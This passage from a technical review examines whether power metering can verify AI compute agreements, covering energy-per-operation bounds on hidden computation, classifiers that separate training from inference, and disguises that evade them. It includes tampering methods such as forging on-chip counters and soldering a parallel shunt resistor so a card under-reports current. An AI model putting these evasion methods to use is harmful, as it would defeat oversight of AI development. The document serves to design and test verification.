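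Real sites have many users behind one meter. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) tested a detector on recordings from three meters at the California Institute of Technology, the largest on a campus supply with a capacity of 5.5 megavolt-amperes. Sixteen H100s at full power would use about 0.2% of that capacity, so a modest change in power use elsewhere on campus could hide them. Other equipment also pulses at regular frequencies, and the detector needed a week to learn these so that it could ignore them. Vercellino and colleagues note that landlords of shared data centres often cannot see the power use of individual racks or servers.

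### Trust in the instrument

An accurate reading is of little use if the operator can change it before the verifier receives it. Gargiulo and Kulp note that the operator's software could report invented on-chip readings, or replay readings recorded during permitted work while something else runs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H100 has no tamper-evident log and that anyone with sufficient privileges on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The chip has a "confidential computing" mode that protects data from the host, but other researchers have found cheap ways to break it, and NVIDIA does not claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks.

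To make on-chip readings trustworthy, the chip could sign each one with a secret key that the operator cannot extract. The path from the sensor to the signature would also need protection. Kimpson and colleagues note that the necessary tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Even a validly signed reading could be wrong if someone had altered the sensor. Yang and colleagues mention that some overclockers, who run chips beyond their normal limits, already short-circuit the shunt resistors to let their cards exceed the power limit. Soldering an identical resistor in parallel with the original would halve the resistance, and the card would then report half the current it was drawing.

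To use an external meter, the verifier needs physical access to install it and a way to keep it secure. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. In their analysis of power traces, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter's errors average out to zero. This is reasonable for random noise, but a miscalibrated meter that reads 2% low will still read 2% low after a year. The verifier must also inspect the wiring, because the meter doesn't record power that arrives by another cable.

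## How well energy reveals the number of operations

Even with a perfect, tamper-proof meter on a single chip, an auditor could not calculate the number of operations by dividing the measured energy by a fixed energy per operation, because the energy per operation varies too much. Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on an A100, then calculated how much undeclared computation it could hide.

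### A straight line whose slope can change

Their model of a chip's power is

P(t) = r(t) F(t) + P₀(t)

Here P is the power at time t, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. The overhead P₀ is the power the chip draws without doing any arithmetic. The model follows from the CMOS power law, with the switching energy in r and the static power in P₀. Adding up the power over an hour, or any other period, gives the total energy:

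E = r̄ N + E₀

The total energy is E = r̄N + E₀, where N is the number of operations, r̄ is their average energy, and E₀ is the energy used by overhead. The verifier knows E but can't calculate N without also knowing r̄ and E₀. Even with no overhead, 200,000 joules could mean 10¹⁷ operations at 2 picojoules each or 2 × 10¹⁷ operations at 1 picojoule each. A more detailed record of power over time would not determine N if the energy per operation and the overhead power could both vary freely, although it may help to identify the type of work.

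N includes every operation the hardware performs, whether or not the algorithm requires it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, having recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Even a perfect count would then leave a third of the operations unexplained, although the operator had hidden nothing.

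For any one workload, the straight line fits very well. Enskat and Wiesner tested a version of it on almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU. With one line for each type of GPU, the predicted power was off by about 10% on average. With a separate line for each combination of GPU type, number format and batch size (how many pieces of text the chip processes at once), the error fell to about 1%, no more than the variation between repeated runs.

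But the slope changes from one workload to another, so estimates of the number of operations from energy can be badly wrong. In the same data, the GPUs performed operations at less than 1.3% of their peak rate at a batch size of 1, compared with 28–44% at a batch size of 128. The number of operations per second rose more than twentyfold, while power rose by only about two thirds.

Large matrix multiplications are much more uniform, but their energy per operation still varies. Liu and colleagues found that treating it as constant on the B200 gave energy estimates off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. Their model cut the average error to 0.7%, but it needed counts of events inside the chip, such as how many bytes moved between levels of memory, which an external meter does not provide.

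### What changes the energy per operation

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much the energy per operation can vary by running the same matrix multiplication in 60 versions, covering every combination of five number formats, six kinds of data and two ways of supplying the data from memory. Multiplying the two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices takes 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations. They ran each version repeatedly for about a second and a half and divided the energy used by the number of operations.

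The lowest result was 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit integers that were all zero. The highest was 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers with a pattern designed to flip as many bits as possible. The researchers also estimated how much each factor matters when the others stay the same:

| Factor | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | Measured |
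| Memory locality | 1.04 | Measured on a task limited by arithmetic |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold range across all 60 versions. Number format matters most because arithmetic on longer numbers uses more circuitry and the A100 has specialised circuits for short ones.

Memory locality (whether the numbers are already on the chip) hardly mattered in the experiment because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect it to matter much more for tasks that fetch more data per operation. For example, at a batch size of 1, a GPU spends most of its time moving weights rather than doing arithmetic. An A100 that drew 200 watts while running at 1.3% of its 16-bit peak rate would use about 49 picojoules per operation, well above any value in the experiment.

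They could not measure the effect of voltage because the computing centre did not let them set the clock speed, which determines the voltage. The chip's power management kept the clock between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. They reasoned that a supply of about 1 volt can typically vary by 10% in either direction, which would change the switching energy by a factor of (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5. If so, energy per operation could vary about 37-fold in total. Liu and colleagues found that the voltage of a B200 barely changes at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the maximum, so the effect of voltage depends on how fast the chip is running.

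Baker and colleagues anticipated some of these difficulties when they proposed estimating operations from power. They suggested that a verifier could assume the operator wants as many operations per second as possible from a given workload. That assumption is reasonable for a company that pays for its chips by the hour, but not for an operator trying to mislead the verifier.

Overhead adds a separate uncertainty, because the test chip's idle power ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. *Energy Calculus* (2026) gives a lower idle range of 40–60 watts for the same chip, and 300–400 watts at full load. The uncertainty matters most when a chip does little work. For an A100 averaging 100 watts over an hour, an overhead of 63 watts leaves 37 watts for computation, while an overhead of 77 watts leaves only 23.

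### The effect of data values

Several other groups have found that a processor's power depends on the numbers it multiplies. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers on an A100. The chip drew about 239 watts when all entries in each matrix were the same and about 398 watts when they were random. Random entries also made the chip 4% slower, so each operation used about 1.74 times as much energy. On an ordinary server CPU, random entries raised power by only 19%.

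The arrangement of the numbers also affected power use. Matrices that were half zeros took as much power to process as completely random ones if the zeros were spread evenly. Bhalachandra and colleagues concluded that power depends less on the values themselves than on how much they change from one row or column to the next.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, found differences in power of up to 38% on an A100, with no change in running time. Just sorting the numbers in the matrices reduced the power. The pattern was similar on the H100 and on the A100's predecessor, the V100, and weaker on a workstation card. Both groups suspect that power depends on how many bits flip inside the chip, but neither observed the flips directly. Gregersen and colleagues found that power tended to be lower when the multiplied numbers had similar bits.

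Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found a related effect by accident while comparing two ways of moving data during training. One seemed faster until they noticed that the two tests used different weights. On a B300, replacing random weights with zeros cut the time for an ordinary matrix multiplication by 21% and for a grouped one, which multiplies several matrices at once, by 39%. These figures come from a single run that did not record power.

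A plausible explanation is that a chip at its power limit can run faster when each operation uses less energy. Liu and colleagues describe this for large matrix multiplications on the B200, where the running time is roughly the energy required divided by the power limit. A B200 that stays at its limit of 1,000 watts uses 3.6 million joules in an hour, whatever data it processes. If the data make each operation use less energy, the chip performs more operations in that hour, but the measured energy stays the same.

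Data values probably affect energy use less in ordinary work than these extremes suggest. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, processing random numbers meant to resemble a real model's data took about as much energy as processing the pattern designed to flip the most bits. A verifier who trusts the operator could therefore assume energy use near the top of the range, but one who does not must allow for the whole range, because the meter gives no information about the data.

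### An hour at 300 watts

Suppose a meter shows that an A100 averaged 300 watts for one hour, which is 1.08 million joules. If the verifier knows that the chip spent the hour on large 16-bit matrix multiplications, the measured range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. These figures already include the idle power of a busy chip. Dividing gives

1.08 × 10⁶ / (2.19 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

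1.08 × 10⁶ / (1.10 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

so the number of operations is uncertain by a factor of two. If the verifier does not know the number format, the range is 5.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, a factor of about 25.

The chip's speed also limits how many operations it could have performed in an hour. The test programs reached at most 247 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 8.9 × 10¹⁷ in an hour, slightly less than the upper end of the 16-bit range. A verifier who wanted to allow for better programs would use the chip's published peak of 312 trillion per second, or 1.12 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, which is too high to rule out any of that range.

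If the operator had declared only 10¹⁷ operations in 16 bits, each would have used 10.8 picojoules, about five times the highest figure for 16-bit matrix multiplication. The declaration could still be true if the work involved a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic. Unusually high energy per operation is therefore a reason to ask what the chip was doing, but it doesn't prove that the chip performed more operations than the operator declared.

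### The largest undeclared computation

A verifier usually has a declaration to compare with the reading, and so needs to know how much more could have run without the total energy looking suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues call the answer β:

β = largest number of undeclared operations the reading cannot exclude / machine capacity

Machine capacity is the number of operations the chip could perform in the period at its peak rate for the number format of the declared work. An A100 using 16-bit numbers has a capacity of 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, so a β of 0.1 would allow for about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ undeclared operations per hour.

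The calculation assumes a perfect meter. It also assumes that the declared work ran in the declared format, which the verifier would have to check by other means. Undeclared work can only increase the total energy, so the verifier becomes suspicious only if the total exceeds what an honest run could have used.

The available energy sets one limit on undeclared work:

β_energy = [h (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀/F_max] / r_extra

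- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation.
- ΔP₀ is the width of the range of possible overhead power.
- F_max is the peak rate in the declared format.
- r_extra is the lowest energy per undeclared operation.

The first term in the brackets is energy that could have powered something else, because the verifier must accept a total based on r_high even though the declared work may have used only r_low. The second term allows for overhead in the same way. Dividing by r_extra converts this unexplained energy into operations.

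The chip's capacity sets the other limit, because undeclared work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free:

β_capacity = (1 − h) γ

Here γ is the chip's peak rate in the undeclared work's number format divided by its peak rate in the declared work's format. An A100 can perform 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, so γ is 2 if the declared work uses 16 bits and the undeclared work uses 8.

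β is the smaller of the two limits. As declared work increases, the energy limit rises because there is more honest work whose energy is uncertain, while the capacity limit falls because there is less free time. A chip that is fully occupied with declared work has a β of zero. Since the operator decides how much work to declare, the verifier has to assume the worst case, where the two limits meet.

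For 16-bit declared work, r_high − r_low is 1.09 picojoules. After allowing for a 5% meter error, Kimpson and colleagues put ΔP₀ at 41.2 watts. For r_extra they used 0.51 picojoules, the lower confidence limit for the energy of each extra 8-bit operation on a chip that was already running. This is less than the 0.786 picojoules in the 60-version experiment because an extra operation does not add to the chip's idle power.

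With these values, the limits meet when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. Over an hour, that is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ declared operations, whose energy is uncertain by about 515,000 joules. The uncertainty in overhead adds 148,000 joules. At 0.51 picojoules each, the total of 663,000 joules would be enough for 1.3 × 10¹⁸ undeclared operations, which gives

β = 1.16.

The result can exceed 1 because it counts fast 8-bit operations against a capacity measured in slower 16-bit ones. If the verifier knew that any undeclared work also used 16-bit numbers, the worst case would be 0.66. That assumption might be fair for an operator secretly training a frontier model, since Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit integers unsuitable for this. They get 0.91 for undeclared 8-bit work when they use the speeds their own programs reached instead of published peak speeds.

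The 1.16 figure assumes that every quantity takes its most unfavourable value at once, which may not be possible on a real machine. In a laboratory test, the researchers showed that undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity could pass the energy check. They therefore place the true worst case between 0.41 and 1.16 for a verifier who checks only the meter and the number format.

### What would narrow the range

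Better information about the declared work would reduce r_high − r_low, and stronger assumptions about undeclared work would raise r_extra. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column shows how long 10,000 A100s would need, at the given β, to perform 10²⁶ undeclared operations, the reporting threshold in the former US order:

| Added condition | β | Time to reach 10²⁶ undeclared operations |
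|---|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 11 months |
| The verifier has re-run the declared work and knows the clock speed and memory use | 0.34 | 3 years |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured examples | 0.071 | 14 years |
| Overhead is that of a chip with data loaded | 0.059 | 17 years |

These times assume that the result for one chip applies to every chip in a cluster, which nobody has tested. At the demonstrated 0.41, the same cluster would need two and a half years.

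By re-running the declared program on the same data, the verifier can measure its energy per operation directly and no longer has to allow for every possible set of data values. The remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the verifier's chip and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. Measurements on three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, and a difference of that size would give a β of 0.29 to 0.32. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

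For this step, the verifier must also know the operator's clock speed. Otherwise the verifier cannot rule out that the operator's chip ran at a different voltage, and β would stay near 1 even after re-running everything. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the operator cannot forge, the data centre could fix the speed by policy, or an antenna near the chip might detect it from radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use.

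**A minimum energy for useful work.** The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. To find a more realistic minimum, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. The two configurations they tested used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per extra operation. Setting r_extra to 2.53 picojoules, the lower confidence limit for the first configuration, reduces β to 0.071.

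This condition has the largest effect in the table and is the hardest for a verifier to justify. Two configurations of one layer do not show that all useful computation uses at least as much energy. The verifier cannot measure the energy per undeclared operation without first finding the undeclared work, so the figure rests on an assumption about what the operator would want to run.

The lowest idle reading came from a chip that no program had yet used. A chip that is working throughout the period has data loaded and draws more power, so Kimpson and colleagues could leave out the lowest readings. This narrows the range for overhead, reducing ΔP₀ to 31.3 watts and β to 0.059. About 70% of what remains comes from overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead through a trusted channel, leaving only the meter's tolerance, β would fall to 0.030.

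### From one chip to a data centre

All these values of β come from A100s, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020, in a single computing cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but each type would need its own measurements. Even for the A100, the worst case may be higher than 1.16, because the researchers could not vary the clock speed as an operator could. Widening the 16-bit range by the assumed voltage factor of 1.5 would raise the 1.16 figure to between 1.3 and 1.5.

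They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, treating it as a trusted laboratory instrument. An external meter's calibration error, and any cooling or conversion losses it recorded, would widen the range of possible overhead and so increase β.

Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a whole facility or derived a formula for one. Many chips share the same power supply and cooling, and the operator decides which chips do the declared work, how busy each one is and which number formats they use. The amount of undeclared work that a single reading for the building could miss depends on these choices, and how to calculate the maximum is still an open question.

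## Telling training from inference by the pattern of power draw

Kimpson and colleagues designed β to limit the amount of undeclared computation, whatever its kind. An hour of training can use as much energy as an hour of inference, but power rises and falls differently in the two, and a meter that takes readings often enough records the difference. Four studies from 2026 test whether a verifier could use this difference to find hidden training.

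### The rhythm of a training run

During the forward and backward passes of a training step, a chip does dense arithmetic and its power stays high and fairly flat. The optimiser update does little arithmetic per weight, and its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can move weights to and from memory, so power dips until the next forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp, who recorded this dip on an H200, think the update is the most distinctive part of training. Inference lacks the dip because it has only forward passes.

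Large runs have a second, much bigger dip. Each GPU processes its share of the batch, and all of them must combine their gradients before any can start the next step. Power falls across the whole cluster at once while they exchange data and wait for the slowest GPU. Newkirk and colleagues recorded this square-wave pattern on eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model. Estimates of the dip's depth vary widely. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a drop of about 30%, with the high-power phase filling 55–80% of each cycle. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on equipment for smoothing such swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

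A building's meter can register only the slower changes in GPU power draw. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), its power supply holds the input current steady for one or two mains cycles, so a whole facility's load takes roughly 50 milliseconds to change.

A regular alternation between two power levels produces narrow lines in the spectrum, which is a plot of how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the size of these lines. If the levels differ by ΔP and the high level lasts for a fraction D of each cycle, the variation at h times the repetition frequency has amplitude

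A_h = (2ΔP / hπ) |sin(hπD)|.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that the power draw of 100,000 H100s swings by 66.7 megawatts. If the high-power phase fills 80% of each cycle, the spectral line at the repetition frequency has an amplitude of 24.9 megawatts. The same formula gives about 20 megawatts for the line at twice that frequency.

The same paper gives a measured range from one repetition a second to one every tens of seconds, though many accounts put it at about once a second. The best public recording comes from Dominion Energy, a US electricity company. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 100-megawatt AI training load whose current had spectral lines at 0.4 and 0.8 hertz, which corresponds to one cycle every 2.5 seconds. Observers at first mistook this rhythm for a stability problem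 in the grid. The spectrum changed every few days, and on one day in July both lines vanished.

Inference draws power less regularly than training. A language model first reads the whole prompt in a short burst of heavy arithmetic called prefill, then generates tokens one after another, which is called decode. Serving software usually groups requests by continuous batching, which lets them join and leave the group at every step. The amount of work therefore changes from step to step, and the power varies over a broad range of frequencies, with none dominant. Krajacic and colleagues add that inference may involve fewer servers working in sync, so its power swings may also be smaller.

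### Classifying work from on-chip readings

Rahman and Tajdari read nine values from each GPU's own telemetry once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They calculated 166 features from each 30-second window, such as the average power and how regularly the power draw repeated. They then fitted a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each vote on whether the window contains training.

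The forest correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs not used to train it, but wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would have about 300 chips flagged at any moment. A verifier could require stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari's forest worked well on new hardware when it was fitted to several GPU models. Accuracy stayed above 99% when they fitted it to eight models and tested it on the ninth, but a forest fitted to a single consumer card was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips.

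The changes over time matter because the level of activity alone is ambiguous. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari compared the arithmetic intensity (the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory) of 286 configurations of inference and similar work on an H100 with that of training. Of these, 101 fell within the range for training, and prefill matched training almost exactly. The paper also argues that energy will remain a strong clue, since training on a text takes about three times as much energy as reading it. But to use that ratio, an auditor would need to know how much text the chip had processed, which the telemetry does not include.

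Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 kinds of disguise and refitted the classifier after each round. When they left one kind out of the fitting data, the classifier identified it with 92.2% accuracy on average. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs. They designed two kinds with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Without having seen examples, the classifier caught 43% of one, which was the hardest kind to catch, and 87% of the other. It caught 59% of the second-hardest kind, which did not rely on that knowledge. Once it had seen examples of a kind, it caught all training disguised that way. How well it works against a clever operator therefore depends partly on whether the verifier has anticipated the disguise.

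Some disguises also used extra power outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and subtracted the GPU's own reading from the total. The difference was 68–80 watts during ordinary work but 180–230 watts during several kinds of disguised training, which kept the CPU busy. A meter on the server could therefore detect some training that on-chip readings miss. It could also be used to check the on-chip readings, which an operator might forge.

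### Classifying work from the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe on the supply cable of one H200 to make 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long. Of these, 680 come from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and are divided equally between inference and three forms of training. The other 250 cover non-AI work and an idle chip. A random forest again classifies the recordings, first by whether they contain AI work and then by whether that work is training or inference. It uses 30 features that describe the pattern of the current and do not depend on its overall size.

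The classifier correctly identified work as training, inference or non-AI 97% of the time for models that were not in its training data. Labelling everything as training, the most common class, would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from about 10 million to 38,000 readings a second, so a much cheaper instrument might do almost as well.

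The inference recordings contain only forward passes over fixed batches of text, much like prefill. Each model used the same batch size for inference as for training, which makes the comparison fair. But the recordings include no decode, so the 97% result does not show how well the classifier would work on a chip that generates answers for users.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four kinds of disguise, which slowed training by 28–69% on the models they measured. With the kind under test left out of the fitting data, the classifier caught at least 99% of the disguised runs for three of the kinds and 48–88% for the fourth. To improve on this, they added a rule that looks for a single optimiser update anywhere in the recording. It calculates the depth of the deepest dip as

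depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current's strength) / (median strength over the recording).

An idle moment also causes a dip, but the remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise, so the rule counts a dip as an update only if more than half of its spectral power lies below 10,000 hertz. With this rule, the classifier detected 98–100% of the fourth kind. Gargiulo and Kulp set the minimum depth so that the rule flagged none of the inference or non-AI recordings used to calibrate it, but it caused some additional false alarms on recordings left out of the calibration.

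### Tracking the rhythm at a facility meter

A verifier who can't reach the cables inside a server might still be able to meter a row of racks or a whole building. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for this situation and tested it on simulated power data. In their simulation, one large training run uses 90% of the AI power and eight smaller jobs share the rest. They compare this with the same facility running inference in place of the large run. Each recording lasts five minutes.

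The simulated training runs followed Ko and Zhu's model, with 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, plus a slow drift in speed. Real runs drift because every GPU waits for the slowest, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can delay all of them for tens of seconds to hours. This drift moves the peak in the spectrum. A conventional test for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs with no drift, but only 59% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 hertz and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 hertz.

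Kimpson and colleagues instead follow the moving line, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The tracker divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame it calculates the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, and compares each value with the median for that frame:

L = ln(power at this frequency / median power in this frame)

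It then picks one frequency in each frame so as to trace the path with the highest score:

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

For example, a line 7.4 times as strong as the median has an L of 2. If it stays at one frequency, V is 2. If it moves by one step of 0.0625 hertz between every pair of frames, the path loses almost 1 per frame, so V is about 1. Random fluctuations also have peaks, but at unrelated frequencies from frame to frame, so a path that follows them loses too much by jumping. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, which was chosen so that 1% of recordings without the large training run would exceed it.

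At this threshold, the tracker detected every run with up to 0.4 hertz of drift, and 96% of runs with 1.5 hertz.

**The minimum meter.** With the minimum meter described earlier (two readings a second, each averaged over half a second), the tracker still detects about 90% of runs or more. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies a variation of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

For a cycle of one second, this factor is 0.64 with half-second averaging and zero with one-second averaging. In the simulation, going from half-second to one-second averaging cut detection from 94% to 32%. Taking only one reading a second lowered detection to 33%. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast variations before sampling. With a sharp filter of this kind, the meter would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

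Some electricity companies already have suitable instruments, such as Dominion's grid sensors, which report 30 times a second. The 0.4-hertz rhythm that Mishra and colleagues describe would keep 76% of its amplitude even if readings were averaged over one second. Slower runs are more of a problem for the tracker than for the meter, because a run that takes ten seconds per step repeats at 0.1 hertz, below the range the tracker searches. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could extend the range downwards by using longer frames.

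They also tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all, and the tracker detected at least 95% of recordings at 43 of them. A variant tested separately was the most effective, hiding 73% of five-minute recordings without slowing the hardware. But with this disguise, a small language model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss. Whether a frontier model would need a similar increase is unknown.

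Frontier training lasts for weeks or months, so a verifier can combine many recordings. For each one, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference recordings that score at least as high, and multiply a running total by 1/(2√p). A recording with a typical inference score (p = 0.5) multiplies the total by 0.71, while one that scores higher than all 5,000 simulations multiplies it by 35. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. If the recordings are independent, this rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% or less, however long the verifier watches. Within a day, it caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. For nearly all the others, the total did not tend to grow, so watching longer would not have helped.

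### Checking a chip against its declared work

A classifier needs examples of training and may miss a disguise that wasn't among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it hard to identify a chip's work from power alone if a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. It suggests that inspectors instead record the physical signature of permitted work and investigate any later departure from it. Baker and colleagues would let the verifier make these recordings on its own hardware, but the signatures would then have to match those of the operator's chips, and someone might have tampered with the verifier's hardware beforehand.

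Kimpson built a check of this kind for a single H200 running a 168-million-parameter language model. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The check scores five-second windows of current with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the reference recordings by choosing a feature and a cut-off value at random. An unusual window has few close neighbours, so it takes only a few splits to separate from the rest and gets a high score. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a second set of reference recordings exceed. The alarm starts when three of five successive windows are above the threshold.

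Kimpson fitted the forest without any examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of windows for every kind of disguised training in the study. On the test day, the declared inference contained 188 hidden episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The check found all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, though for 47 an alarm was already on when the training started.

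The check raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip spent less than half an hour on decode and no time on prefill. There were no alarms during decode, but the period was so short that this result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip. Scores for declared work (0.39 to 0.68) also overlapped slightly with those for undeclared work (0.66 to 0.71).

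Kimpson repeated the test with incomplete reference recordings, which contained only decode. The alarm was then on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An alarm that is on this often makes the check useless, but the verifier would notice the problem at once.

A more dangerous error occurs when idling is missing from the first set of recordings but present in the second. The forest gives idling high scores because it was absent from the first set, and these scores raise the threshold from 0.57 to 0.79, above the scores for training. The check then missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared decode or idling, so nothing in its output showed that it was failing.

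An operator who trains a model while the reference recordings are made can cause the same silent failure. If the first set contains training, the forest learns to treat training as normal. The threshold is the score that 5% of the second set exceeds, so it rises to the level of training once training makes up about 5% of that set. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must be able to rule out training during the recordings.

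Running some known training as a test would expose some failures. The check with the idling error flagged only 0.17% of windows of known training, while a working check flagged all of them. But when the second set was contaminated with just enough training to hide the least conspicuous disguised run, the check still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The test examples therefore need to be as inconspicuous as the training the verifier is looking for.

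Signatures also change from day to day. With a reference made from a few minutes of decode, the check flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode recorded on other days, so the verifier needs recordings from several sessions. An operator that serves many models would have to provide recordings of each kind of work, and nobody has tested how well the check handles that much variety. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be AI work, since non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation.

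### Innocent look-alikes

A facility meter can't distinguish training from other work that draws power in the same pattern. Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers that separated their simulated training from inference without error, then tested them on five loads that produce no trained model. These included a repetitive non-AI calculation, a power-management cycle, inference with requests arriving in regular bursts, and a run that discards its updates. Every classifier flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. A better classifier would not solve the problem, because no method that uses only the power record can distinguish two loads with the same record.

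The power draw of a single A100 under a varying load includes a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz caused by the card's own controller. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could list such frequencies for each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with the known vibrations of their instruments. But this range includes 0.4 hertz, the frequency of Dominion's 100-megawatt training load, so ignoring it could hide real training. The size of the swing may help distinguish the two, because controllers on separate cards do not act in step. Their combined swing should grow roughly with the square root of the number of cards, while the swing from synchronised training grows in direct proportion to it. With 10,000 cards, the controllers' swing would be a hundred times weaker relative to training than with one.

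Other equipment can also produce a regular rhythm. Mishra and colleagues show a voltage recording from a data centre that was not training AI, with lines at every whole number of hertz caused by regular dips in the voltage. Because the recording is of voltage rather than power, it does not show that the tracker would have raised a false alarm, but a line at 1 hertz would be in the middle of the tracker's search range.

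Some inference workloads are much more regular than a chat service. An operator may run a model over a large batch of stored questions, for instance to evaluate it, or set aside a group of servers for prefill alone. In both cases, many chips repeatedly run forward passes together and transfer data in between. Kimpson and colleagues expect that the resulting power draw could resemble that of training at a facility meter, though they have no measurements of it.

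On a single chip, prefill has already caused false alarms. Kimpson fitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings and tested them on new ones. The version fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4% of prefill windows as training, while the version also fitted to disguised training flagged all of them. The added examples made the classifier harder to fool, but they also made it misclassify an honest operator's prefill as training. A verifier would not have discovered this without recordings of that operator's prefill.

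Equipment that smooths power draw to protect the grid can also hide training that nobody meant to conceal. Engineers are developing this equipment because large swings in power draw can excite oscillations elsewhere in the power system. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones, aiming to meet grid limits for any training load. *EasyRider* also proposes a rack-level design.

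Partial smoothing may not matter much. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker's detection rate fell by at most 2 percentage points when something between the chips and the meter removed up to half of the swing around the training frequency. When it removed 90% or more of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, detection fell to 45–63%. If an energy store absorbed the whole swing, the building's meter would record no rhythm. The verifier would then have to meter the supply between the store and the chips, or the store itself, which charges and discharges in time with the training. If the store is inside the racks, the meters would have to be there too, which is much more intrusive than metering the building's supply.

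### Comparing the evidence

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Main result | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | On-chip readings, up to eight GPUs in one server | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one H200 | 97% accuracy on unseen models | 48–88% detected, or 98–100% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole facility | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute recordings, 87% of runs within a day |
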